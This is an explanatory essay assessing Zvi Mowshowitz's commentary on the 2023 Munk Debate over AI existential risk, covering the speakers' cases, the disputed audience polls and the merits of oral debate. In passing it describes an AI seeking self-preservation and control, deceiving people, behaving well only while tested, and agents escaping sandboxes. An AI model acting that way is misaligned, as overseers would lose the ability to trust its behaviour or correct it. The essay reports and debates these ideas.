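# Zvi Mowshowitz's assessment of the 2023 Munk Debate on AI existential risk

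## What was the 2023 Munk Debate, and what did Mowshowitz write about it?

The Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence took place in Toronto on 22 June 2023. Four scientists debated whether AI research and development poses an existential threat, meaning one that could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who publishes a long weekly roundup of AI news, discussed the debate in a few paragraphs a week later. By his own account, he chose not to watch it, so his assessment is second-hand. He criticizes the event itself, and oral debate in general, more than either pair of speakers.

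### The event and its speakers

Munk Debates, a Canadian charity that stages public debates, held the debate at Roy Thomson Hall. Its listing for *The Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives a start time of 7 p.m., and its *Munk Dialogue on AI* records that the hall sold out. The speakers debated the resolution "AI research and development poses an existential threat". ChatGPT had come out seven months earlier, and the organisers' summary in *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) lists worries that followed its release: deepfakes, mass propaganda, the concentration of power in a few companies and the loss of control over powerful AIs. Only the last is plainly existential. Rudyard Griffiths, who moderated, told one of the speakers beforehand that the organisers had deliberately set the bar high.

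Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued for the resolution. Bengio was a professor at the Université de Montréal and scientific director of Mila, Quebec's AI institute. Tegmark, an MIT physicist who had moved into AI research, was president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. Earlier in 2023, he and Elon Musk had led a public call to pause work on large language models, the text-predicting systems behind ChatGPT.

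Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against the resolution. LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta and, according to the notes to Munk Debates' *Be it Resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat*, a professor at New York University. Mitchell was a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for complex systems, and had written a popular introduction to AI. Bengio and LeCun, two founders of the modern field, were on opposite sides. They had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton for their work on deep learning.

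Karl von Wendt, who does public outreach on AI risk, described the debate's format in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023). Each speaker had six minutes to open and then a short rebuttal. About forty minutes of open discussion followed, and then closing statements. The organisers polled the audience on the resolution before and after, and declared the con side the winner on a small swing. The poll that Mowshowitz relies on covered, by his description, both the resolution and whether the debate was worth watching. The organisers' published results include nothing on the latter.

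### What the two sides argued

On stage, Tegmark said the pro side had a light burden of proof: "We're just arguing that the risk is not zero percent." LeCun called the risk negligible. A listener could accept both statements, and the resolution, read literally, left the two men little to disagree about. They differed mainly on the size of the risk. LeCun compared it to the risk of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which Tegmark put at one in 100 million, while von Wendt understood Tegmark to put the risk from AI above 10 per cent.

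Griffiths had interviewed all four speakers before the debate, and The Hub (2023), a Canadian online publication, printed the transcripts. They set out the pro side's reasoning at more leisure than the stage allowed. Tegmark saw three ways in which AI could wipe people out:

- **Rogue AI.** A system relentlessly pursues a goal that does not match human goals, and people perish as a by-product, much as humans have driven species extinct by clearing rainforest for money.
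- **Malicious use.** Even an AI that always obeyed its owner would be lethal in the hands of someone who wanted to kill as many people as possible.
- **Competition.** Companies, armies and governments that hand their decisions to AI outcompete those that do not, until people neither control the economy nor contribute anything to it. Tegmark thought this the most obvious route and the least discussed.

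Bengio addressed why a machine would want to harm anyone. He pointed to the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting an AI to pursue what its makers intend. Whatever goal an AI has, it must keep running to reach it, so self-preservation becomes a useful subgoal. To keep running, it may need to control its surroundings, including people, and it may please or deceive them to get that control. The goal that engineers write down also never quite matches the one they had in mind, and a very capable system can amplify the mismatch. Bengio did not claim to know when superintelligence (AI far more capable than people across most intellectual tasks) would arrive. He told Griffiths that it might take a few years or a few decades, and that the slow response to climate change was reason enough to start work at once. He had changed his own mind because recent systems had improved so much from more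 computing power and data alone.

During the debate, Bengio also argued that LeCun, for all his optimism, kept proposing ways to make AI safe and had therefore granted that there was a problem to fix. Von Wendt first listed "10 to 50%" as Bengio's estimate of existential risk, but Bengio wrote in to correct it. The range was for the chance of superhuman AI, and it came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop.

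On the con side, LeCun expected human-level AI but considered its safety an engineering problem, like making turbojets safe. He argued that people would build machines with no drive to dominate and would not build anything they could not make safe. Mitchell argued that AI capable of posing an existential threat was nowhere in sight, and that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already causes, such as misinformation and bias (the distraction argument).

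### Who Mowshowitz is

Mowshowitz described his background in The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Safety Debates with Zvi Mowshowitz*, a podcast interview released in July 2023. He was a competitive game player, then a trader, and tried to start a few businesses. In 2020 he began writing about COVID on his blog, *Don't Worry About the Vase*, because he works out what he thinks by writing. When that subject faded, he joked on Twitter that weekly AI posts would replace the weekly COVID posts. Readers wanted them, and he had written more than 10,000 words a week since then.

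Mowshowitz came to the debate already expecting AI development to turn out quite badly unless people acted to change its course. He had followed the subject for over a decade, since reading an exchange between the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson on whether an AI could rapidly improve itself beyond human control. He had stayed out of the field because he thought his math was too weak for the theoretical work of the time.

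Mowshowitz told the host, Nathan Labenz, that the roundups have two purposes. A reader who ignores AI news all week should be able to visit once and miss nothing important. Over months, the posts should also show how he reasons, so that readers can form their own understanding of what is happening instead of adopting his conclusions. The format requires him to judge many things quickly, including some he has not seen himself.

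That pressure affects recorded speech most. Labenz mentioned a recent tweet in which Mowshowitz had asked whether he should watch the debate between Tegmark, LeCun and their partners. Mowshowitz replied in general terms that he has always had trouble processing speech and can follow detailed talk at only about 1.3 times normal speed. He reads a transcript at least twice as fast as that, probably three or four times. A ninety-minute debate would take him about seventy minutes to watch and perhaps twenty or thirty to read. He did not tell Labenz whether he had watched it.

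### What he wrote

Mowshowitz published AI #18, subtitled "The Great Debate Debate", on 29 June 2023. In the introduction, he asks whether debate is worthwhile at all, a question people were discussing because of a public row over whether a scientist should debate Robert F. Kennedy Jr. on Joe Rogan's podcast. He cites the Munk Debate as an example of a real debate on existential threat "that by all accounts didn't go great", wording that suggests he was relying on other people's reports.

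The section headed "Debate Debate" is much further down and runs to fewer than five hundred words. Mowshowitz names the four speakers, gives links for anyone who wants to "take one for the team", and says he will not be watching, "because this is quite the damning poll". He gives no other reason there, and the point about his difficulty with audio comes from the interview. By his description, the poll showed almost no movement on the resolution, but a clear shift from thinking the debate worth watching to thinking it not worth watching. He concludes that it "failed to generate good engagement". He does not explain why the audience voted as it did on the resolution.

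Mowshowitz also considers oral debate in general a poor way to find the truth, though better than silencing one's opponents. He thinks constructive discussion is much better, and better still when combined with a written exchange. He says he remains confused about formal scientific review. He argues that debaters have every incentive to repeat a few short, effective points, and he promises a separate post on the subject.

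Mowshowitz turns to the arguments only after this, and he says he took them from a post about how the speakers talked past each other and changed the subject. The description fits Steven Byrnes's *Munk AI debate* (2023), which had appeared two days earlier and lists AI #18 among the posts that link to it. Byrnes had watched the debate and tried to be fair to the con side, but he openly favoured the pro side and put the chance that AI causes human extinction within fifty years at more than 10 per cent. Mowshowitz reduces the con side to one sentence, in which Mitchell denies that AI could have dangerous capabilities and warns of distraction, while LeCun grants the capabilities and trusts people to act responsibly. He replies with only a few words in brackets and punctuation that signals disbelief. His readers therefore got the con side's case as a much shorter summary of an opponent's summary.

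Mowshowitz gives the pro side little more attention. He writes that it offered no new arguments, "so doubtless you know them already", and sees no reason why it should have, since it only had to show a non-zero risk. Tegmark had said much the same on stage. Mowshowitz does not discuss any specific argument by Tegmark or Bengio. He does report other people's disappointment that the pair had not made their case more crisply, and he suggests that people worried about AI risk rehearse their message and strategy before any further debates.

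Such complaints were common among sympathetic viewers. Byrnes objected that Bengio nearly conceded that the risk matters only if superhuman AI is less than twenty years away, a concession Byrnes thought unnecessary and wrong. Von Wendt thought the pro side explained its case well but would still have been hard for newcomers to follow. He wanted it to begin by stating two principles, that a highly intelligent system can have almost any goal and that most goals give such a system reasons to seek power, and to return to these whenever the con side said that a clever machine would have no motive to do harm. This is more specific than anything in AI #18, whose criticism of the pro side is limited to presentation.

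LeCun appears again in a later section on the difficulty of aligning superintelligence. Mowshowitz notes that LeCun "had a debate this week" and discusses his new proposal to test AI systems for benevolence before releasing them. Mowshowitz objects that LeCun explains neither how such a test would work nor what benevolence means. He adds that he would be eager to see details, and more eager to see Meta run a test of any kind. He does not say that LeCun made the proposal in the debate, so the paragraph is better read as a comment on LeCun's wider position than on his performance in Toronto.

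The previous roundup, AI #17, came out before the debate, so it contains no assessment of it. A reader's comment beneath it includes software test output time-stamped 18:13 UTC on 22 June, nearly five hours before the debate began. The roundup does show how Mowshowitz regarded one of the speakers, LeCun, at the time. In a passage on the investor Marc Andreessen, whose arguments he found incoherent, he puts Andreessen on a "do not cover" list "with LeCun".

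Mowshowitz told The Cognitive Revolution that he had started writing the separate post on debate that same day. He considered debate, like democracy, the worst option except for all the others, and had asked a chatbot for ten more things that fit that description. He said about five of them were really good.

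## Does his criticism of LeCun and Mitchell hold up?

Mowshowitz's criticism of LeCun and Mitchell is only partly fair. His replies to the distraction argument and to LeCun's proposed safety test raise real problems, but his summaries omit most of what the two argued. He makes Mitchell's position sound more absolute than it was and leaves out LeCun's technical proposal. Some of his better replies come from other parts of AI #18, where he is answering different people.

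### Mitchell's case

Mitchell argued that nobody is close to building a machine that could threaten humanity. In her interview with The Hub, she described existing systems as tools with no desires or agency of their own. People learn from infancy by acting on the world and seeing what happens, and much of what they learn never gets written down. Language models learn only from text, so she doubted they could have the same kind of knowledge. She would not guess what AI might be like in 500 years.

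She also thought news reports exaggerated what AI did by itself. Her example was a *New York Times* report that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had hired a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. Mitchell looked into the story and found that a person had suggested hiring someone and done all the typing. GPT-4 could not use the web. Her correction was sound for that system, but it applies less to current AI agents, which use computers and websites themselves.

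According to Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, an automatic summary of the recording, Mitchell also said that people had wrongly predicted dangerous superintelligent machines in the 1950s and 1960s. She called it a fallacy to imagine a machine that is smarter than people in every way but lacks common sense. She argued that a machine clever enough to fix climate change would understand that the people asking did not want to go extinct.

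Mitchell told The Hub that misuse by bad actors was the only plausible route to catastrophe. She doubted that AI would give them a new way to destroy humanity, because society has many layers of protection against a sudden shock. On stage, she noted that instructions for making weapons were already online.

Mitchell argued that talk of extinction distracts from disinformation and bias, and could lead to severe restrictions that deprive people of AI's benefits in science, healthcare and education. She also suspected a commercial motive, because it is "great marketing" for a company to call its product powerful enough to destroy humanity.

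Mowshowitz overstates Mitchell's position when he says she denies that AI "could possibly have dangerous capabilities". She accepted that AI could do serious harm, but doubted that it posed an existential threat in the foreseeable future. He answers her warning about distraction by asking whether people should believe false things. That would be a good reply to someone who thought the threat was real and wanted to keep it quiet, but Mitchell thought the threat was unfounded.

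### LeCun's case

LeCun thought engineers could control human-level AI by design. In Video Highlight's account, he proposed "objective-driven AI", which would pursue objectives set by its designers, who could also build in safety constraints and emotions such as empathy. They would start with a system about as smart as a mouse and check that it behaved before making it smarter. He told The Hub that the early systems would run in a sandbox, a closed computing environment, where people could turn them off.

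LeCun did not expect such machines to want power. He argued that people seek dominance because they evolved as a social species with a hierarchy, as baboons and chimpanzees did. Orangutans have no such desire, so he concluded that intelligence does not require it and engineers can leave it out. This does not answer Bengio's argument that a machine might seek control as a means to some other goal.

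LeCun also trusted people to stop if the engineering failed. His example was nuclear-powered cars and rockets, which engineers seriously considered in the 1950s and then gave up as too dangerous. He argued that if bad actors got powerful AI, the good people, who are more numerous and better funded, would have more powerful AI. He pointed out that social media companies already rely on AI to remove terrorist propaganda and hate speech.

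LeCun admitted to Griffiths that nobody had built his design, "so we don't know if it works". He called current language models "intrinsically unsafe" and said they would remain so even if scaling them up produced human-level intelligence. He did not believe it would, and he bet that these models would disappear within five years. His optimism therefore depended on a different technology replacing them.

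Mowshowitz reduces all this to trust in people to act responsibly. The economist Joshua Gans, who supported LeCun's side before and after the debate, similarly summed up LeCun's message as "trust us as engineers and scientists" in *Why I am not worried about Superintelligent machines killing us all*. LeCun made him "very nervous" about trusting scientists to work out the problems, though Gans's worries were short-term and unrelated to superintelligence. Mowshowitz fairly describes the impression LeCun left, but he represents LeCun's reasons poorly because he leaves out the objectives, the constraints and the testing in stages.

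### The post behind the summaries

Byrnes's headings match Mowshowitz's description of the post he relied on. The list is called "Five ways people were talking past each other", and three of the five entries begin "Ambiguously changing the subject". Byrnes described these confusions:

1. The speakers disagreed about whether to count efforts to prevent a disaster. LeCun saw no existential threat because people would solve the problem, while the pro side wanted people to admit the threat so that they would solve it. Byrnes compared this to fires spreading through a city. To an outsider they are not much of a problem, but the fire chief thinks about them constantly.
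2. They drifted into how soon dangerous AI might arrive and whether language models would lead to it. The resolution mentions neither. If astronomers found a giant meteor due to hit Earth in 2123, Byrnes wrote, nobody would object to calling it an existential threat.
3. Both sides made substantive arguments in ways that also conveyed a mood. He thought this was probably good for winning a debate and bad for finding the truth.
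4. All four speakers, and the moderator, slid from whether the threat exists to what policies would be good or bad.
5. Mitchell moved the discussion to which problems deserve attention first.

Byrnes then tried to identify the beliefs behind the con side's arguments. He wrote that LeCun thinks he knows in broad outline how to build a human-level AI that stays subservient. Byrnes thought this design would produce AIs that pursued their own interests with no regard for people. If Byrnes is right, LeCun's answer to bad actors fails too, since there may be no powerful good AI to stop the bad one.

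Byrnes listed four points he would try to persuade Mitchell of. One was that nobody should be 99 per cent sure that a given advance in AI is more than thirty years away. Another was that thirty years is still part of the foreseeable future, since people plan that far ahead for climate change and retirement. He also included the point that a machine can have common sense about facts without caring about right and wrong, as some intelligent human sociopaths do. This is a good reply to Mitchell's argument about the clever machine with no common sense, because a system could know exactly what people want and be indifferent to it.

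His last point was that a threat can be real even if nobody has a tested mathematical model of it. If astronomers saw a fleet of alien spaceships approaching, there would be no such model, but it would be wrong to call the danger negligible. The example supports his point, but it does not show that AI resembles the fleet, which astronomers can already see.

Mowshowitz left out Byrnes's main disagreement with LeCun, which was technical. In AI #18, Mowshowitz reports that LeCun trusts people to behave well, but not that LeCun had a design or that Byrnes had reasons to think it would fail.

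### The distraction argument

Mowshowitz's fullest reply to the distraction argument is to an editorial in the journal *Nature*, which had made the same complaint as Mitchell. He calls this argument "a fully general counterargument for never doing anything about anything". Anyone can dismiss a problem by naming another that deserves more attention. Byrnes made the same objection to Mitchell directly, arguing that by her logic climate change distracts from obesity, and obesity distracts from the attack on the US Capitol.

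That goes a little too far, because attention and money are limited. One reader told Byrnes that a government would be wrong to spend billions rescuing one man from Mars while it neglected causes where the money would do more good. Byrnes agreed that such trade-offs exist, but comparing two problems requires estimating how likely and how bad each one is. Extinction from AI deserves attention, even if other causes get somewhat less, if its chance is above 10 per cent, as he believed, but it deserves none if the chance is one in a "gazillion". The distraction argument depends on the chance being low, so it can't help show that the chance is low.

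This refutes the argument as a case against the resolution, but it doesn't address Mitchell's other worry, that exaggerated fear could lead to harmful restrictions. That worry is about policy, and its strength also depends on how large the risk is.

Mowshowitz's second reply is that the two goals support each other, because all plausible ways to reduce extinction risk also help with present harms. If researchers learn to control an AGI (AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks), they can almost certainly use a version of the same method on GPT-4. But methods that work on weak systems may fail on dangerous ones.

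This is convincing for research on control, but it goes too far as a claim about every plausible measure. A cap on the size of future AI systems would do nothing about a biased hiring program already in use. Byrnes claimed only "some overlap". His example was that large AI models are hard to inspect, which makes both today's recommendation algorithms and a future runaway system harder to manage.

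### Testing for benevolence

By Mowshowitz's account, LeCun thought that testing AI for benevolence before release would be sufficient. Mowshowitz raises four problems.

Mowshowitz first asks how anyone would carry out the test. The con side partly answered this in the debate. LeCun wanted checks at each stage of development and, according to Video Highlight, his side pointed to existing safety rules for automated driving. But testers can measure whether a car brakes in time, and no comparable measurement exists for good intentions.

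Mowshowitz also doubts that the result would hold in conditions unlike the test. A system that behaves well without money, internet access or power over anyone has not faced the choices it would face with all three. Testing in small steps reduces this difference but cannot eliminate it, because the most important step is the first one at which the system could do irreversible damage.

A capable system might also recognise that it was being tested. Whatever its goals, it would then have a reason to behave well until release, so passing would be weak evidence of how it would behave afterwards. In 2023 this was mainly a worry about future systems. Recent models sometimes recognise that they are being evaluated, so testers now have to deal with the problem in practice.

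Finally, Mowshowitz asks what "benevolence" means and what it would imply for the future. A benevolent machine might obey people, like the "subservient" machines LeCun wanted, or it might overrule them for their own good, so a test designed for one kind could fail the other.

Mowshowitz's objections refute the claim that a test would be enough, though they don't prove that testing is useless. LeCun's best defence would be that testers could rely on the system's underlying safe design, but he said himself that this design had not been built yet.

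Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, reports that LeCun blames leaky sandboxes for recent incidents in which AI agents went rogue. If he is right, those agents needed no desire for domination to cause trouble, which fits what he said in 2023, but developers also failed at the containment he had counted on. An engineer could reply that people made jet engines safe by learning from failures. Tegmark had challenged that comparison in his opening statement, arguing that step-by-step improvement suits technologies whose accidents people can survive and may not suit superintelligence. The incidents so far have been survivable, so they cannot settle that disagreement.

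### Four ways to dismiss the risk

Mowshowitz's most useful tool for judging the con side is in yet another part of AI #18, where he explains why Geoffrey Hinton came to fear AI. He identifies four positions, any one of which would justify carrying on at full speed:

- People will not build AI that is capable enough to be dangerous.
- People will build it, but they can align it with their intentions.
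- Unaligned AI would be harmless.
- Human extinction would be acceptable.

He says he has seen people seriously defend all four. Hinton had relied on the first, and when he stopped believing it, he had nothing else to rely on.

This list separates the two con speakers well, though Mowshowitz does not apply it to the debate. Mitchell mainly held that people will not build dangerously capable AI, at least in the foreseeable future. Her argument about common sense comes closer to the claim that a very intelligent machine would be harmless. LeCun mainly held that people can align what they build, and he promised that they would stop if they could not. According to the table of positions in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, LeCun thought superintelligence was possible in the foreseeable future and Mitchell did not. Byrnes understood Mitchell to think that LeCun's research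 programme would fail.

Gans complained that neither speaker had used the third position, and he supplied a version of it. He argued that even if superintelligence arrived, it would have little reason to fight people for the Earth, since most of the universe's resources are elsewhere. He added that a machine planning to upgrade itself would face its own control problem, because the upgraded version might compete with it.

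Mowshowitz concedes that the worried side mostly has to win on all of these points together. That sounds like a heavy burden, but doubt about each point can still leave a substantial risk. The following numbers are invented. Suppose a sceptic estimates:

- a 40 per cent chance that people build AI capable of overpowering humanity;
- a 30 per cent chance that, if they build it, they fail to align it;
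- a 25 per cent chance that, if they fail, the result is an existential catastrophe.

This person thinks the pro side is probably wrong at every step, but the overall risk of catastrophe is still 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.03, or 3 per cent. The calculation leaves out the fourth position because it is a value judgement and does not change the odds.

The sceptic would have to put every step at about one in 460 to reach the asteroid figure of one in 100 million with equal doubt at each step. If only the figure Mitchell doubts changed, the chance of anyone building such AI would have to be about one in 7.5 million. A risk that small requires near-certainty somewhere in the argument, which a general case for doubt does not provide, though Mitchell could fairly reply that made-up numbers are the kind of speculation she objects to.

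### What LeCun and Mitchell say now

Mitchell was still criticising exaggerated claims about AI in a later public discussion at Princeton. In *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan recalls her example of asking ChatGPT for a picture of a room without an elephant. The picture included an elephant, but ChatGPT assured her that there was none. Narayanan explained that the chatbot was separate from the image generator and could not see the picture. The example supports her warning against assuming that fluent systems understand what they are doing, but it has little bearing on how capable later systems might become.

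LeCun has left Meta and now works on "world models" at his own company, AMI Labs. Dina reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026) that he considers language models a dead end. His bet that they would disappear within five years runs until mid-2028, but they are still the technology he is arguing against.

LeCun is at least as confident about safety as he was in Toronto. Forlini (2026) gives his position in the headline, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"* (박, 2026), a Korean news report, covers his appearance in Seoul that October, when he rejected calls from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to moderate the pace of development. He called an AI takeover science fiction and said progress would be too gradual for an all-powerful AI to appear suddenly. He also said that, with proper safety standards, developing AI would be safer than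 building jets.

LeCun also said in Seoul that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity and, outside mathematics and software development, only reproduces what people already know. Mathematics and software development are large exceptions, especially since Tegmark and others had worried about AI that could write and improve its own code. LeCun now says that developers can fine-tune language models (train them further) to avoid giving dangerous answers, though in 2023 he called the same kind of model intrinsically unsafe.

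## Did the debate change minds, and what do the polls show?

The debate changed few minds on balance. The audience moved about three points towards the con side, a shift small enough that the faulty second vote or random switching could explain it. A different poll put Mowshowitz off watching the debate. It probably came from his own Twitter followers, and it seems to have compared people who had watched with people who had not.

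### The audience vote

Before the debate, 67 per cent of the audience voted for the resolution and 33 per cent against. The organisers also asked whether people might change their minds, and 92 per cent said yes. Griffiths called this extraordinary and possibly a record for the series.

According to von Wendt, the voting system apparently broke down during the second vote, at the end of the debate, and the organisers later asked people to vote by email. One audience member wrote that the voting page would not load. Griffiths asked for a show of hands in the meantime. The recording shows a result of 61 to 39, but the organisers later published 64 to 36.

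Accounts of the swing also differ by a point. *The Munk Debate on AI R&D*, a blog post from the following week, puts the con side's gain at 4 per cent, as does a reader's copy of the official tally beneath von Wendt's post. Munk Debates now lists a swing of 3 per cent. The reader suspected rounding, which could explain the difference. If support fell from 67.4 to 63.6 per cent, those figures would round to 67 and 64, but the 3.8-point drop would round to 4. The best final figure is therefore 64 to 36, a swing of three points.

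The con side won even though almost two-thirds of the voters still disagreed with it, because Munk Debates picks the winner by the change in votes. *Munk Debate*, a page on the website of the former Israeli ambassador Michael Oren, describes the winner as the side that gets more people to change their positions. The published totals don't show how many people changed their positions. Munk Debates (2023) stated in a notice that "only 3 percent" of the audience changed their opinions, but three points is the net change. If ten people in every hundred had moved to the con side and seven had moved the other way, seventeen would have changed their minds and the net change would still have been three points.

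Von Wendt doubted the result because nobody knew how many people had answered the email. If, for example, 500 randomly chosen people had replied, the margin of error would be about four points either way, which is more than the swing. The respondents probably weren't a random sample either. People with strong feelings about the evening had more reason to answer, and they had time to read other people's opinions first.

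Von Wendt also thought the real shift might have been larger. He counted the raised hands of the people sitting behind the stage in the video and found almost a tie. Griffiths did not seem to see a clear majority in the hall either. This is weak evidence, since one block of seats may not represent the rest, but it means the error could be in either direction.

### A small shift in the expected direction

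Three points is a small swing for this kind of event. Open to Debate, an American series that also polls its audiences before and after, published an analysis of 119 of its debates in which the winning side gained an average of 10.3 points, excluding undecided voters. Audiences moved most on science and technology, where the median gain was 15.3 points. Munk Debates' *Two-State Solution Debate* records a 13-point swing to the con side on whether Israel should support a Palestinian state.

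The direction of the change is unsurprising, because in the same 119 debates a side that started out popular tended to lose support, especially on science and technology. *Winning a Debate* examines 88 debates from the same series, formerly called Intelligence Squared. In seven of them, the side for the resolution began with at least 60 per cent, and the side against won six. That sample is tiny, and the pattern did not appear when the side against began far ahead.

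The economist Robin Hanson had noticed the same tendency in 27 earlier debates, which he discussed in *Why Refuse To Debate*. He guessed that giving each side half the time makes their positions seem more equally plausible. His debates also appear to come from the same series, so these findings overlap and should not count as three separate confirmations.

Even random switching would produce a shift like the one in Toronto. The following numbers are an illustration, not an estimate of what happened. Suppose a tenth of each camp changes sides for no good reason:

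- The pro side loses 6.7 points and gains 3.3, so it falls from 67 to 63.6.
- The con side loses 3.3 points and gains 6.7, so it rises from 33 to 36.4.

If the same share of each camp switches sides, the larger camp shrinks because it loses more people than it gains. If just under 9 per cent of each camp switched, the swing would be three points, as in the published result.

The pro side could have been slightly more persuasive than its opponents and still lost. If 10 per cent of its supporters had left and 11.2 per cent of its opponents had come over, the result would still have been 64 to 36. *Winning a Debate* describes a real case, a 2018 debate on whether safe spaces are dangerous. The side for the resolution persuaded 44 per cent of its opponents and lost 26 per cent of its own supporters to them. It also attracted more of the undecided voters, but its share of the vote fell by one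 point while the other side's rose by ten.

In Econlib (2020), the economist Bryan Caplan, who had just won a debate under this rule, called it deeply flawed. He pointed out that a debater cannot lose if nobody holds their position at the start.

Random switching can narrow a majority, but it produces a tie only if half of each camp switches. If the show of hands behind the stage represented the hall, the con side probably persuaded people, though the published count can be explained without such persuasion.

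### The worth-watching poll

In the worth-watching poll Mowshowitz cites, 60 per cent of one group thought the debate was worth watching, while 66 per cent of another thought it was not. He notes that people in the second group had valued the debate enough to watch it themselves. He describes the difference as a shift in the audience's views, but the two figures come from different people, so they cannot show that anyone's opinion changed. Measuring a change would require asking the same people before and after they watched.

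Mowshowitz does not say who ran the poll, but it was probably his own. On The Cognitive Revolution, Labenz described Mowshowitz's tweet about whether to watch the debate as "crowdsourcing what you should watch". A poll of his followers would fit that description and explain why he took the result as advice to stay away. But Labenz did not mention any answers or percentages, so the connection is unproven.

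The result still reflects poorly on the debate. People who choose to watch something usually expect to like it, so one would expect viewers to judge the debate more favorably than people who didn't watch. Viewers were much harsher, which suggests that the debate disappointed them.

How far this applies to other viewers depends on who answered and how they understood the question. If Mowshowitz asked whether he personally should watch, "no" could just mean that he would learn nothing new. He knew the arguments well, and many of his followers presumably did too. One sceptic about AI risk thought the arguments were shallow on all sides but still considered the debate a decent introduction for a layman, and the Toronto audience was more like that layman than like Mowshowitz.

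About two-thirds of the viewers who answered the poll would not recommend the debate, which is a narrower finding than Mowshowitz's conclusion about poor engagement. He does not say how many viewers answered.

It is also unclear which poll he means when he writes that views "on the question", presumably the resolution, moved very little, "within the margin of error". He may mean the audience vote, since its three-point swing fits his description and a reader of von Wendt's post wondered about the margin of error there too. But the sentence continues his account of the "damning" poll, which may also have asked about the resolution. If he means that poll, he never mentions the audience vote, and this comparison too would be between different groups of people.

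### Rival explanations of the shift

Other people had more to say about why the pro side lost ground. They based their explanations on the debaters' performances, without evidence from the voters, and some of the loss may have been noise.

Von Wendt had skipped to the end of the video and seen the 61 to 39 result before he watched the debate, so he was trying to explain a six-point loss, twice the published figure. He thought the con side had benefited from simple rules of thumb that anyone can follow without knowing the subject, such as "people have always been afraid of technology" and "don't trust the media when they hype a problem".

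He also suspected that Mitchell had helped LeCun by dismissing the threat so firmly. LeCun seemed moderate next to her, so people who were unsure could side with him. Von Wendt called these ideas highly speculative, but concluded from them that Bengio might have done better with a more extreme partner, such as Yudkowsky. Some readers disagreed because they expected Yudkowsky's manner to put people off. One preferred the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who had debated Mitchell before.

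Several readers blamed Tegmark. One accused him of attacking straw men, appealing to authority and shifting the burden of proof to the other side. This reader already agreed with LeCun and Mitchell, but still came away closer to Bengio's view. Another thought the pro side had the better arguments but missed chances to use them. For example, it could have replied, as Byrnes did to Mitchell, that an AI might understand human goals without caring about them.

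One reader of Byrnes's post, who was sympathetic to the pro side, wanted a concrete scenario and complained that its advocates still jumped from exponential progress to disaster without giving the steps between. Byrnes replied that a debater only has to show that extinction is worth considering. He would describe AIs as a new intelligent species that could copy itself and eventually run billions of robots, while nobody had a good way to check whether it meant well.

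A second reader, who doubted the existential threat, found this the most convincing version of the argument. The reader recognised that people pick holes in any specific story, but found it even less convincing to say that an AI would find a way because it was clever. A debater could start with Byrnes's general picture and keep one worked example ready for anyone who asked how the disaster would happen.

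Tim Scarfe and David Foster, who reviewed the debate on a podcast, made a similar complaint from the other side. They thought Tegmark had described AI's enormous "blast radius" without giving a credible mechanism for extinction. They also called it speculation when Bengio argued that machines would develop a desire for self-preservation. They strongly agreed with Mitchell but found LeCun too vague as well. If vagueness lost votes, the con side should have lost some too, so their criticism does not explain why that side gained.

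Two other suggestions would better explain a small shift. A reader of von Wendt's post noticed that the speakers didn't explain what an existential risk was until partway through. Some people may have voted for the resolution at first because they had general worries about AI, then voted against it once they understood that it meant something like extinction, even though their expectations about AI hadn't changed.

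Another reader pointed out that news coverage had already presented the case for worrying about extinction in more detail than the case against. People who had followed that coverage had more reason to move toward the con side, because its arguments were newer to them.

A vote for the resolution could express anything from a belief that extinction was likely to a feeling that nobody could rule it out. A different resolution might have made the vote easier to interpret. *Munk Debate on AI*, a short commentary written two years later, suggests "We should slow down AI capabilities research for the sake of humanity", which would at least have committed its supporters to a course of action.

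### His advice to the pro side

Mowshowitz does not choose between these explanations. He only repeats the complaints about crispness and advises rehearsal, though his phrase "as we'd have hoped" indicates that he supported the pro side.

Mowshowitz thought the pro side needed no new arguments because it only had to show a non-zero risk. He was right about the standard of proof, at least on Tegmark's reading of the resolution. But the audience vote was judged by how opinion shifted. The pro side started with two-thirds of the room, so to win it had to keep those people and also persuade some of the remaining third. Familiar arguments had presumably already persuaded most of the people they were going to persuade, so the pro side had a reason to look for new ones.

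Mowshowitz's readers probably knew the arguments already, but the audience in Roy Thomson Hall was much less familiar with them. If the purpose was to explain the threat to newcomers, clear delivery mattered more than originality, so his advice to rehearse makes sense.

He does not say what the preparation should involve. One of von Wendt's readers wanted the pro side to explain at the outset how little it had to prove, answer the con side's likely arguments in advance, and stress that companies have too little incentive to pay for safety that benefits everyone. Emphasising the low standard of proof carries a risk, because Tegmark did so and another reader accused him of shifting the burden. An argument that seems obviously fair to people who already worry about AI can sound like a trick to those who don't, so the pro side would need to rehearse in front of sceptics.

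Elsewhere in AI #18, Mowshowitz gives more practical advice on seeking political action on AI. He thinks worried people should say plainly what they believe is necessary, even if it sounds extreme. He also thinks they should be ready to suggest smaller steps when asked what a government or an individual can do, because "Shrugs are unacceptable". He does not apply this advice to the debate, whose resolution was only about whether the threat existed.

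## Is he right that oral debate is a poor way to reach the truth?

Mowshowitz is probably right that staged debates are a poor way to settle hard questions, but his explanation is less convincing. He thinks debaters do best by repeating a few short points, yet in a study of 108 American debates, the winners tended to discuss more of their opponents' points than the losers did. He also liked parts of another AI debate held two months after the Munk Debate.

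### The argument

In AI #18, Mowshowitz writes that oral debate is bad at getting people to engage with each other, showing where they agree and disagree, and bringing them closer to the truth. He says listeners judge a speaker by the weakest argument and remember whatever they hear repeatedly, so he expects debaters to stick to a few points.

If listeners judge a case by its weakest argument, speakers have a reason to withhold valid arguments that would help listeners reach the truth. Suppose a speaker has three arguments that deserve 9, 7 and 4 out of 10. All three support the conclusion, so anyone trying to judge it fairly would want to hear them all. But the speaker would get a 4 for presenting all three and a 9 for presenting only the best.

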